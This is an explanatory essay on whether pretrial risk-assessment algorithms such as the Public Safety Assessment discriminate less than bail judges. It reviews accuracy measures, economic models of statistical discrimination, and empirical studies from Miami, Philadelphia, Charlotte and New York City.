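# Do algorithmic predictions discriminate less than human decision-makers?

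## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Judges, lenders, employers and child protection workers often decide what to do about a person by predicting what that person will do. Many of them now have a risk assessment tool, a formula that turns recorded facts about a person into a score for some future event, such as a missed court date or an unpaid loan. Researchers in economics, law and computer science disagree about whether these scores discriminate less than the people who would otherwise decide alone. Much of the evidence comes from American criminal courts, where the simplest case is the bail hearing, in which a judge decides whether someone awaiting trial goes home or to jail.

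Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanor (a minor offence). He missed one court date, last year. He has never served a jail or prison sentence and has no record of violence.

The judge sees the man in person, including his race, his clothes and the way he answers her. These are salient cues, features that catch a decision-maker's attention whether or not they help predict anything. She also hears the lawyers and, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, will usually know something about the strength of the evidence and about his family, job and housing.

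The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a free points table that four American states and many counties use. It uses only the defendant's record. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that supports the tool. The percentages come from a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) and describe the released defendants in the data on which the PSA is based.

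| Fact in the record | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | none | 2 |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 |
| Score on the scale from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of defendants with that score who had the event | 31% | 48% |

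If he had turned 23 before the arrest, he would have two fewer points, his score for a new arrest would drop to 4, and the matching rate would fall from 48% to 30%. Nothing he says in court changes these numbers. The PSA does not recommend jail or release, so someone has to choose a cut-off. A court that detained everyone with a score of 5 or above would detain him. A judge who heard that he lives with his mother and starts work on Monday might release him, but she might also jail him because of how he looked.

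Supporters of the tool argue that it weighs the same recorded facts in the same way for everyone, using a formula that outsiders can test. Critics argue that police and courts with a history of discrimination produced those records, so the formula repeats their discrimination and makes it look objective.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues for algorithms on the condition that developers must store the training data and the model and open them to examination. Without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Some critics object to more than missing records. Ruha Benjamin argued in 2019 that racial bias is often an inbuilt feature of algorithms, hidden by talk of progress and efficiency, according to a summary in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

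### Which decisions rest on prediction

The law presumes that defendants awaiting trial are innocent, so punishment is not a reason for a bail judge to jail them. The judge instead has to predict whether a defendant will come back to court and whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. Parole boards make a similar prediction about prisoners who might leave early.

Sentencing depends only partly on predicting whether someone will reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, point out that a sentencing judge ordinarily weighs retribution and deterrence as well. A judge may imprison an accountant who emptied a pension fund, even if he is very unlikely to do it again, because he deserves it or to deter other accountants. That sentence wouldn't show that the judge had misjudged his risk. Judges and tools are therefore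 easier to compare in bail than in sentencing, where a gap between the judge's decision and the score may reflect a different aim.

### What the tools are and how well they predict

Most courts use simpler tools than the word "algorithm" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most instruments now in use come from older actuarial statistics. The only advanced machine-learning system they could identify in real use was at the Pennsylvania parole board, which ran a random forest, a method that pools the predictions of many decision trees. Outside reconstructions suggest that even COMPAS, the commercial tool at the centre of a later dispute over unequal error rates, is close to a weighted sum, though its vendor publishes little about it.

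The PSA's construction is typical of the older approach. Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, working under contract to a philanthropic foundation, began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to Stanford Law School. They kept about 750,000, dropping incomplete records and defendants who had stayed in jail, since nobody could observe what those defendants would have done if released. They then tested hundreds of facts, including interview answers about subjects such as work, family and drug use. The interviews did not improve the predictions, and the developers kept nine facts, all from the current case or the criminal history. They used a logistic regression to estimate how much each fact raises the odds of each outcome, then rounded the results into whole points that a clerk can add up by hand.

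More elaborate methods might not predict much better here. They do best on data with complicated patterns, such as images or free text, while a court record contains a short list of facts like age and prior charges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence that machine learning beats the older formulas at predicting crime mixed. The distinction still matters because economists have often compared judges with machine-learning models that no court uses. If such a model does better than judges, that doesn't show that the PSA does too. Complaints about inscrutable models also have little relevance to a points table that anyone can download.

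Reviewers mostly report a tool's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) explains the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Reviewers use the AUC because the share of predictions that come true is misleading when the event is rare. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time but gives the court no useful information. The AUC depends only on how the tool ranks people, so it can be calculated without choosing a cut-off.

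Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 across 16 studies that each had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. An AUC of 0.70 means that, given one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the tool ranks the first as higher risk seven times in ten.

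The two reviews describe these overlapping numbers very differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial results typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the sentencing results poor to moderate. Fazel and colleagues note that there is no agreed scale of adjectives for an AUC. They also give reasons to discount the higher figures. Small studies and studies with a developer among the authors tended to overstate performance, and 14 of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias in their methods. "Moderate" seems about right, because the tools predict better than chance but are still wrong about many people.

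Desmarais and colleagues found that predictive validity was generally comparable between racial groups where the studies allowed a check, but it was notably lower for defendants of colour in three comparisons.

### What the judge knows and the tool does not

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a compact way to set the judge and the tool side by side. Let Y be the outcome, such as a missed court date. Let X stand for the recorded facts: age, charges, criminal history. Let U stand for facts about the case that the judge can learn and the database lacks, such as an expression of remorse. And let ε stand for noise, meaning influences that carry little or no information about the outcome, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. Then

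- the tool's prediction is Ŷ_M = f(X);
- the judge's prediction is Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε).

Here f and g are the rules that turn information into a forecast. The judge has more information than the tool, but also more distractions. Whether she predicts better than the tool depends on whether U helps her more than ε hurts, and on how consistently she applies g across cases.

U occurs in real cases. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail cases before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they computed a large set of small decision trees that reproduced the rulings about as well as any simple rule could. In about 18% of cases, every tree got the ruling wrong. They read the paperwork for 100 of these cases. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two incompatible boxes ticked. In others, the magistrate knew something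 that the county's data did not contain. One defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. Two other men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One, who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, got a personal bond, which means release without paying, while the other, who had punched his wife repeatedly and struck their three-month-old child, did not.

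The same study also shows how inconsistent g can be. In similar cases, a magistrate's ruling matched his or her own earlier rulings 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Not all of that disagreement is noise in the strict sense, since much of it seems to come from magistrates following different rules. Models of two magistrates produced different results in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Whether the disagreement comes from noise or different rules, a defendant's ruling depends on which magistrate hears the case. The study did not track what defendants did after release, so it cannot show which magistrate predicted better.

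U and ε can be hard to tell apart. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a gang tattoo as an example of U, but it belongs there only if tattooed defendants reoffend more often than their records alone would suggest. If they don't, the tattoo is noise that a judge may mistake for useful information, with no easy way to check from the bench. X can also carry information about race, even though the tools leave race out. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so age can act as a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait without recording it directly.

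### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to treat as one: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and whether judges decide better once they have the score. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. A tool can predict fairly well but still less accurately than the judge, and even a more accurate tool can leave decisions unchanged because judges ignore it. They conclude from the evidence that the tools do predict outcomes, that results are mixed on whether they predict better than judges, and that giving judges the score has at most modest effects on how well they decide.

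Each question has a counterpart about discrimination. The first is whether the tool works equally well for different groups. The second is whether it would produce smaller gaps between groups than judges do, and the third is whether those gaps shrink when judges receive its advice. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics comes from using evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

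### Words for discrimination and for error

Discrimination is one kind of unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates complaints that compare one person or group with another from complaints that someone got less than they were due. A tool that works equally badly for everyone is open to the second kind of complaint. Discrimination is a complaint of the first kind, and American law has two main forms of it.

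Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as with a job notice that reads "no women may apply". It need not be motivated by dislike. Statistical discrimination means using a group's average to fill gaps in what a decision-maker knows about an individual. For example, an employer might turn down a woman of 52 because women over 50 leave sooner, on average, than men of that age. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, the law forbids such a decision even if the average is correct. The PSA similarly adds two points for anyone under 23 because of how other young defendants behaved. All prediction from records relies on group averages of some kind, and the argument is about which groups a decision-maker may use.

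Disparate impact concerns rules that are neutral on their face but burden one group more than another without sufficient justification. If a police force requires recruits to run at a certain speed and far fewer women than men pass, the force must show that the job requires that speed. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not cover disparate impact, but some civil rights statutes do.

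Federal agencies are cutting back enforcement of the disparate impact standard. In July 2026 the Education Department dropped it from its rules on race and national origin. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) lists the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission among the agencies that had already withdrawn guidance. By October the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines for employers, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These moves change agency rules but not the civil rights statutes.

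A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom records show the predicted event. If police rearrest 30 of every 100 released defendants in a group, its base rate is 30%, regardless of how many actually reoffended.

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged as high risk among those who do not go on to have the event. In a teaching example from the University of Toronto, a tool flags 60 of every 100 people in a group, of whom 48 have the event and 12 do not. In total, 48 of every 100 people do not have the event, so the false positive rate is 12 out of 48, or 25%. This is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 12 out of 60, or 20%.

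Calibration, in the sense that matters for discrimination, means that the predicted event is equally common among people with the same score, whatever their group. If 31% of white defendants who score 4 for missing court fail to appear, then about 31% of black defendants who score 4 should too. The PSA's developers reported similar failure rates by race and sex at each level. Statisticians also use the word for a match between the rates a tool forecasts and the actual rates. A good AUC doesn't guarantee this match, because doubling every forecast wouldn't change how the tool ranks people. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration in this second sense. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, and in one of them it forecast 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

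## How race and other visible cues enter human judgement

A judge who wants only to predict well may still treat two defendants differently because of their race. Economists explain this with a model of statistical discrimination that Edmund Phelps published in 1972 and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain developed in 1977. The model describes employers guessing how productive an applicant will be, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge guessing whether a defendant will be rearrested.

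### Group averages and individual signals

Each defendant has a true risk, q, that the judge cannot see. Within his group, risks vary around an average, μ, with variance σ_q². The judge sees a signal, s, such as her impression of the file and the hearing. It equals the true risk plus a random error with variance σ_e². She combines what she knows about him with what she knows about his group:

estimate = g × s + (1 − g) × μ

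The weight g lies between 0 and 1. A high g exposes her to the error in the signal, while a low g ignores how far this defendant differs from his group. Her average squared mistake is g²σ_e² + (1 − g)²σ_q², which is smallest when

g = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

g rises with the reliability of the signal. If the variance of true risk is four times the variance of the error, g is 0.8. If the signal is pure noise, g is 0 and she can only guess the group average.

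Two defendants might make the same impression, a signal of 25%, but one belongs to a group with an average risk of 20% and the other to a group with an average risk of 30%.

| | Weak signal (g = 0.3) | Strong signal (g = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the man from the 20% group | 21.5% | 24% |
| Estimate for the man from the 30% group | 28.5% | 26% |
| Gap | 7 points | 2 points |

If the judge jails anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%, group membership determines the outcome for every defendant whose weak signal lies between about 13% and 37%. That range narrows to between about 24% and 26% when the signal is strong.

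One of the main hopes for risk assessment tools rests on this mechanism. If a formula makes better use of the recorded facts than a hurried judge does, it relies less on the group average. A formula that leaves race out also has no separate average for each race. It would pull both men's estimates towards the same overall average and, if the groups are the same size, give each man 25%, unless some other input acted as a proxy for race.

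Groups can also differ in how reliable their signals are. Suppose two groups both have an average risk of 25%, but judges read one well (g = 0.8) and the other badly (g = 0.3). A defendant with a signal of 10% gets an estimate of 13% in the first group and 20.5% in the second. With a signal of 40%, the estimates are 37% and 29.5%. Poor signals therefore hurt the safest-looking members of a group and help the riskiest-looking ones. In an early version of *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that black defendants in New York had higher average risk and less precise signals. They also found racial bias that the model cannot explain.

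### Dislike and exaggerated stereotypes

The judge in this model has correct averages and no feelings about either group. Real judges may lack both qualities.

The simplest way to model dislike of a racial group comes from Gary Becker's 1957 work. A judge who cares less about keeping black defendants out of jail might release them only up to a risk of 20%, but release white defendants up to a risk of 30%. She would apply these different limits even if she knew everyone's risk exactly.

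A stereotype instead changes the judge's estimate. Suppose she believes the group's average is 40% when it is actually 30%. With the weak signal, her estimate for the man in the example rises from 28.5% to 35.5%. With the strong signal, it rises only from 26% to 28%. Better information about individuals therefore reduces the influence of both stereotypes and accurate group averages, provided the judge gives it proper weight.

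Pedro Bordalo and colleagues proposed in 2016 that stereotypes grow out of real but small differences. People remember what distinguishes a group from others and overestimate how common it is. In their model, a person's estimate of a group's share in each risk category is the true share multiplied by a ratio raised to the power θ, then rescaled so that the estimates add up to 100%. The ratio is the group's share in that category divided by the other group's share. When θ is 0, beliefs are accurate.

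Suppose 30% of black defendants and 25% of white defendants are high risk, and θ is 1.9. For black defendants, the model multiplies the high-risk share by (0.30/0.25)^1.9, or about 1.41, and the low-risk share by (0.70/0.75)^1.9, or about 0.88. After rescaling, the judge believes that 41% of black defendants are high risk, which is 16 percentage points above the white rate, when the actual difference is 5.

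### Bail in Miami and Philadelphia

Dislike and stereotypes both lead a judge to detain black defendants who are safer than the white defendants she releases. Comparing how often released defendants of each race get into trouble, on average, cannot show whether this is happening. Suppose a judge releases everyone with a risk below 30%, whatever their race. If most white defendants have a risk of 5% and most black defendants have a risk of 20%, the black defendants she releases will get into trouble more often, even though she applied the same rule to everyone. It is more useful to compare defendants at the margin, those she only just decided to release.

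Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, found a way to observe that margin. Courts in both cities assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 white defendants and 12 are rearrested, while a lenient judge with a similar caseload releases 70 and 14 are rearrested. The ten extra releases led to two extra rearrests, so white defendants at the margin have a rearrest rate of 20%. If judges use one standard and predict without racial bias, the same calculation for black defendants should give the same rate.

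The method is valid only if judges affect rearrest solely through the decision to release, and if a lenient judge would release everyone of a given race whom a strict judge would release. The data covered 162,836 cases before seven judges in Philadelphia and 93,417 weekend cases before 170 judges in Miami. The most lenient judge was 54 percentage points more likely to release a defendant than the strictest.

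White defendants at the margin of release had a rearrest rate of 23.6%, while the rate for black defendants at the margin was 1.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap is 22.2 points, or 23.1 points with a method that gives every judge equal weight. Among all released defendants, by contrast, black defendants were 1.9 points more likely to be rearrested than white defendants. Accurate statistical discrimination cannot explain the gap at the margin, because a judge with accurate beliefs and a single standard would stop releasing defendants of both races at the same level of risk.

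The size of the gap is uncertain because both estimates are only just statistically significant (p = 0.027 and p = 0.048). The result also depends heavily on Miami, where the gap was 25.1 points. In Philadelphia, Arnold and colleagues found no statistically significant bias, but they had only seven judges, which is few for this method.

Their explanation is that judges rely on exaggerated stereotypes. Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to be among the riskiest 5%, the kind of modest difference that people exaggerate in Bordalo's model. Judges would have released 70.8% of black defendants if they had applied the standard they used for white defendants to accurate predictions, but they released only 68.8%. Setting the model's θ to 1.9 accounts for the shortfall by raising the average risk that judges attribute to black defendants from 23.5% to 28.8%. The researchers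 chose θ to fit the release rate, so the result shows only that stereotypes could explain the pattern.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Black and white judges appeared to be about equally biased, which is hard to explain by dislike of another race, although the estimates were imprecise. Judges showed no sign of bias against Hispanic defendants, whose spread of risk resembles that of white defendants. Bias also seemed to fall with experience. It appeared lower in Philadelphia, where bail judges were full-time specialists, than in Miami, where trial judges covered the bail court for a weekend once or twice a year. Within Miami, the gap was 48.7 points among the less experienced judges and not statistically significant among the more experienced ones. But neither the difference between the cities nor the difference between the two groups of Miami judges was significant at the 5%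 level.

Black defendants at the margin of release were safer than the average black defendant whom judges released. A judge who ranked defendants correctly but was too strict would release the safest first, so those at the margin would be the riskiest of the released. Arnold and colleagues infer that judges all release some fairly risky black defendants while disagreeing about safer ones. On this reading, judges fail to rank individuals correctly, in addition to any tendency to exaggerate the risk of the group. That makes better prediction look more promising as a remedy. Arnold and colleagues suggest that risk assessments may help, but they did not test one.

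The study also had to count rearrests instead of crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the true offending rate among black defendants at the margin is lower than it looks, and the bias is larger than estimated.

### What a mugshot reveals about the judge

Race is only one of the things a judge can see. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) lists earlier studies that linked judges' rulings to the weather, a defeat for the local football team and whether the hearing fell on the defendant's birthday. Judges also put too much weight on the current charge. Researchers had to think of each of these cues before testing it, whereas Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to find cues that nobody had thought of.

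The data covered arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, from January 2017 to January 2020. After exclusions, 51,751 cases remained. Judges detained 23.3% of defendants in the sample used for the main results. Two models learned to predict the judge's decision rather than what the defendant would do. One used the charge, criminal record, age and sex. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mugshot, which the sheriff's office posts for each person arrested.

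The combined model had an AUC of 0.780, and the mugshot model alone had one of 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so the mugshot model's gain over chance was 0.125, or 45% of the combined model's gain of 0.280. Measured by the share of variance explained, the figure is 27%. These figures are the basis for the paper's statement that the face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation in jailing.

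All the inputs together explained only about 11% of the variance in the judges' decisions, and the mugshot alone explained about 3%. The models lacked the police narrative and what people said in court. Including these would probably make the predictable part of the variance larger and the face's share of it smaller.

Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest mugshot scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference was 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes, 10.2 points between men and women, and 4.3 points between the darkest and lightest quarters by skin tone.

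The researchers tested whether the network's mugshot scores merely reflected race, sex or an untrustworthy look. They had people rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants the judge had jailed, to capture anything else an observer might notice. The guessers were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. All these features together explained 22% of the variation in the scores, and sex accounted for most of that. Black and white defendants of the same sex and age had almost identical scores on average. A ten-point difference in the score was associated with a 7.0-point difference in the detention rate before controlling for all these features, and a 6.2-point difference after.

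To find out what else the network had learned, the researchers built a second system that generates realistic synthetic mugshots. They altered a face step by step to raise its predicted chance of detention, in one example from 13% to 41%, while keeping the photograph plausible. They then showed pairs of these faces to volunteers, who gradually learned to tell which one had the higher predicted chance. When asked what the difference was, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person looked. When the researchers repeated the exercise with pairs designed to differ as little as possible in grooming and skin tone, the volunteers often mentioned a wider, fuller face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

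Other people then rated the real mugshots for both features. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed between the top and bottom quarters by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 points for heavy faces. Controlling for all the other rated features cut the estimate for grooming by about half and left it only weakly significant, but hardly changed the estimate for heavy faces.

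Ludwig and Mullainathan also checked whether the two features were proxies for drug problems, poor mental health, poverty or a baby face. These checks relied largely on raters' impressions of the photographs, so they cannot exclude differences that do not show in a photograph. Fifteen public defenders and legal aid staff did not seem to know about the features either. When asked how judges decide, they mentioned no aspect of appearance except race.

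In a separate experiment, volunteers played the judge. The researchers assigned criminal records to synthetic faces at random and randomly varied how well-groomed or heavy the faces looked. The volunteers were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. Because only the picture changed, a defendant's confidence or way of speaking could not explain the result. The volunteers weren't judges and nobody went to jail, so it remains open whether these features affect real rulings.

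#### Whether the face predicts offending

If thin-faced or unkempt defendants did offend more, a judge who considered those features would be using predictive information, whether or not doing so was ethical. The paper tested the whole mugshot score rather than the two features separately, and found that the score predicted rearrest to some extent among defendants whom judges released.

Among released defendants, mugshot scores did not predict rearrest well enough to justify the judges' reaction. Judges jailed defendants about 7.0 percentage points more often when their mugshot scores were ten points higher. Elsewhere in the data, a ten-point increase in predicted rearrest risk raised detention by 6.1 points. For risk alone to explain the judges' behaviour, defendants whose mugshot scores differed by ten points would have to differ by 11.4 points in rearrest (7.0 divided by 6.1, times ten).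 Among those released, the difference was 6.1 points.

Rearrest figures don't exist for the people whom judges jailed, and the face might have been more informative about them. It would have to be almost five times as informative to close the gap. That would imply a 59-point difference in rearrest rates between the highest and lowest quarters of mugshot scores, whereas people arrested for felonies and for misdemeanors differ by only 7.8 points. Police may also react to faces when they decide whom to arrest, which would make the face look more informative than it is. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. Given their figures, it is possible that the face carries some information about rearrest and that judges react to it too strongly.

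A score from a points table that doesn't use photographs is not affected by a beard or a thin face, so it avoids this source of error. A model trained to copy judges' decisions from photographs would learn the same error.

### Whether better information displaces race

The model of statistical discrimination predicts that the less information decision-makers have about individuals, the more they rely on race. Most direct tests of this prediction come from hiring.

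Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on the first application form. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a conviction and whether his name suggested that he was black or white. Among employers that had used the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more after. Without the record, employers seem to have used race to guess whether an applicant had a conviction. Agan and Starr think these employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race, much like the Miami judges.

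The experiment gives strong evidence about callbacks, but not about who gets hired. It also shows a risk in removing an input because it burdens black applicants, since people who can still see race may use race instead. A formula without access to names or faces cannot use race directly, but a manager or judge who reads its score can.

Evidence on employment itself is less settled. In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen compared places that adopted the laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced employment among young black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the list of laws behind that estimate. The result held up in the survey Doleac and Hansen mainly used, but a much larger survey no longer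 showed an effect distinguishable from zero. This dispute does not affect Agan and Starr's finding, because they observed employers' responses directly.

Job tests give employers more information about applicants. In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a computerised personality test. The share of minority hires did not measurably change, even though minority applicants scored lower on average, and new employees of all groups stayed about 10% longer. A likely reason is that managers had already been allowing for average differences between groups, so the test helped them choose better within each group.

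Of the hiring studies, this one bears most directly on the case for risk assessment tools, because it compares a standardised score with unaided human impressions. It suggests that using a score on which one group does worse need not widen the gap in outcomes. But the gap didn't shrink either, and the group's unchanged share of hires doesn't show that either method was fair. Managers also still made the final decisions, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if hiring depended on the score alone.

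Abigail Wozniak found in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (2015) that state laws encouraging employers to test for drugs raised black employment in the industries that commonly test, by between 7% and 30% depending on the estimate. The gains were largest among less skilled black men. Employers had apparently overestimated drug use among black applicants or been unable to tell who used drugs, and a negative test let applicants show that they didn't.

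A risk score does not give a defendant the kind of proof that a drug test gives a job applicant. The test measures something the employer did not know, whereas a tool like the PSA only reweighs facts that are usually already in the judge's file. This can make the judge's estimate more reliable if she had been reading the file badly.

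## What an algorithm would have done with New York's bail cases

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether New York City bail judges were misreading their files. The researchers trained an algorithm on five years of the city's records and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it.

The records cover arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) later analysed the same data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and counted 1,460,462 cases, 758,027 of which involved a decision about release. In most of the others, police had issued a ticket with a court date, the case had ended at the first hearing, or the court had adjourned it with a view to dismissal.

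New York makes the comparison simpler than it would be elsewhere. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Picard, Watkins and colleagues, 2019) notes that state law stopped judges from explicitly considering whether a defendant was a danger to the public. The official question was whether the defendant would come back to court, so Kleinberg and colleagues trained the algorithm to predict failure to appear. Their headline results use "crime" as a general label, but they count missed court dates.

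The algorithm consists of boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before and whether they have another charge pending. Boosting builds many small trees, fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. The inputs include the current charge and the criminal history but not race. A large set of trees can fit its training cases closely but predict new cases poorly, so the researchers tested the algorithm on cases they had kept out of the training.

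The researchers ranked defendants by the algorithm's predicted risk and simulated jailing everyone above a cut-off. If the cut-off kept the number of people in jail the same as under the judges, missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7%. If it instead kept missed court dates the same, the number of people in jail would have fallen by 41.9%.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Both figures depend partly on what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data, a difficulty researchers call the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the problem to data that come from the same decision system researchers hope to improve.

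Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss court, and jails the other 40 because of something she noticed in the courtroom. If researchers assume that the 40 would have behaved like the 60, they will expect 6 of them to miss court. But if what the judge noticed does predict missing court, the true number might be 15, and an algorithm that released those 40 people would look safer than it was.

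Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. As in Miami and Philadelphia, the two see similar defendants, at least within the same courtroom and shift. Suppose the lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court, while the strict judges release 70, of whom 11 miss court. The researchers can use the algorithm to pick the 15 riskiest of the lenient judges' 85 for jail, which leaves 70 people free, as under the strict judges. If 8 of those 15 missed court, then only 7 of the remaining 70 did, compared with 11 under the strict judges. The researchers don't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved, because all 85 were released and their behaviour is on record.

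The comparison can show whom else to jail, but not what would happen if a court released people whom even the lenient judges had jailed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that, for those defendants, the researchers ran simulations under several assumptions about how much the judges had learned from facts outside the data. They report that large gains remained.

The 41.9% reduction in jailing relies more on these assumptions than the 24.7% reduction in missed court dates. The rules behind both figures use the same ranking, so the rule that jails fewer people releases everyone the other rule releases, and many more. That rule would also help minority defendants most.

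### The same predictions with different cut-offs

Judges detained 31.0% of black defendants and 25.2% of Hispanic defendants. If courts followed the algorithm and kept missed court dates at the judges' level, they would jail 40.8% fewer black defendants and 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants, according to *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* by the law professor Cass Sunstein on Oxford Law Blogs. The last row of this table applies those reductions to the judges' rates.

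| Who decides, and under what limit | Change in missed court dates | Black defendants detained | Hispanic defendants detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | none | 31.0% | 25.2% |
| Algorithm, same total number in jail | −24.7% | 32.4% | 24% |
| Algorithm, same number in jail from each racial group | −24.6% | 31.0% | 25.2% |
| Algorithm, same number of missed court dates | none | about 18% | about 14% |

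The judges jailed 310 of every 1,000 black defendants. With the same algorithmic predictions, that number would be 324 if the city kept its jail population fixed and aimed to prevent missed court dates, or about 184 if it aimed to reduce the jail population. The first number is higher because, when the number of jail places is fixed, each safe defendant who is released makes room for a riskier one, who may well be black too.

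Sunstein overstates the case when he writes that "on any view, the algorithm is not a discriminator", at least compared with the judges. Someone who judges a rule by its burden on black defendants would slightly prefer the judges to the algorithm in the second row. Even in the last row, jailing falls a little less for black defendants (40.8%) than for defendants overall (41.9%), so far fewer black people would be in jail, but they would make up a very slightly larger share of those jailed.

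The raw rates also don't show who is jailed. The 324 people jailed under the algorithm would be mostly different from the 310 jailed by judges, or at least a riskier selection, since the algorithm releases some low-risk defendants whom judges jailed. A black defendant with little chance of missing court could be better off under the algorithm even though black defendants as a group were not. Someone who thinks discrimination means treating equally risky people differently will care more about this than about the change from 31.0% to 32.4%.

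The third row shows that a city could avoid even that small increase by holding each group's detention rate at the judges' level, which reduces the gain only from 24.7% to 24.6%. Designers could also set tighter limits, and Kleinberg and colleagues report that the gains are compatible with smaller racial disparities than under the judges. Sunstein sees an algorithm's main advantage as making such trade-offs explicit, so that a city can see how many missed court dates it would accept for a given racial balance. But a court that sets a separate cut-off for each group is using race to decide who goes to jail, which may be unlawful.

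### What the judges got wrong

The simulation can produce these gains because the judges released many risky defendants while jailing safer ones. Sunstein attributes this mainly to judges giving the current charge too much weight. They treated high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge was minor, and made the opposite mistake when it was serious.

Suppose one man has missed six court dates and is arrested for jumping a subway turnstile, while another has a clean record and is arrested for robbery. A judge who concentrates on the charge may release the first man and jail the second, although the first is much more likely to miss court. The charge is prominent because it is the first thing on the file and the reason for the hearing. The algorithm considers it alongside the rest of the record and weights it only by how well it helps predict missed court dates. A defendant's face is also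 prominent, but it is irrelevant to the decision, whereas the charge is relevant and the judge's error is to give it too much weight.

The judges were also inconsistent. To measure the effect of this inconsistency, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. They then simulated jailing the defendants whom this model rated as most likely to be jailed. The simulated decisions had better results than the judges' actual decisions.

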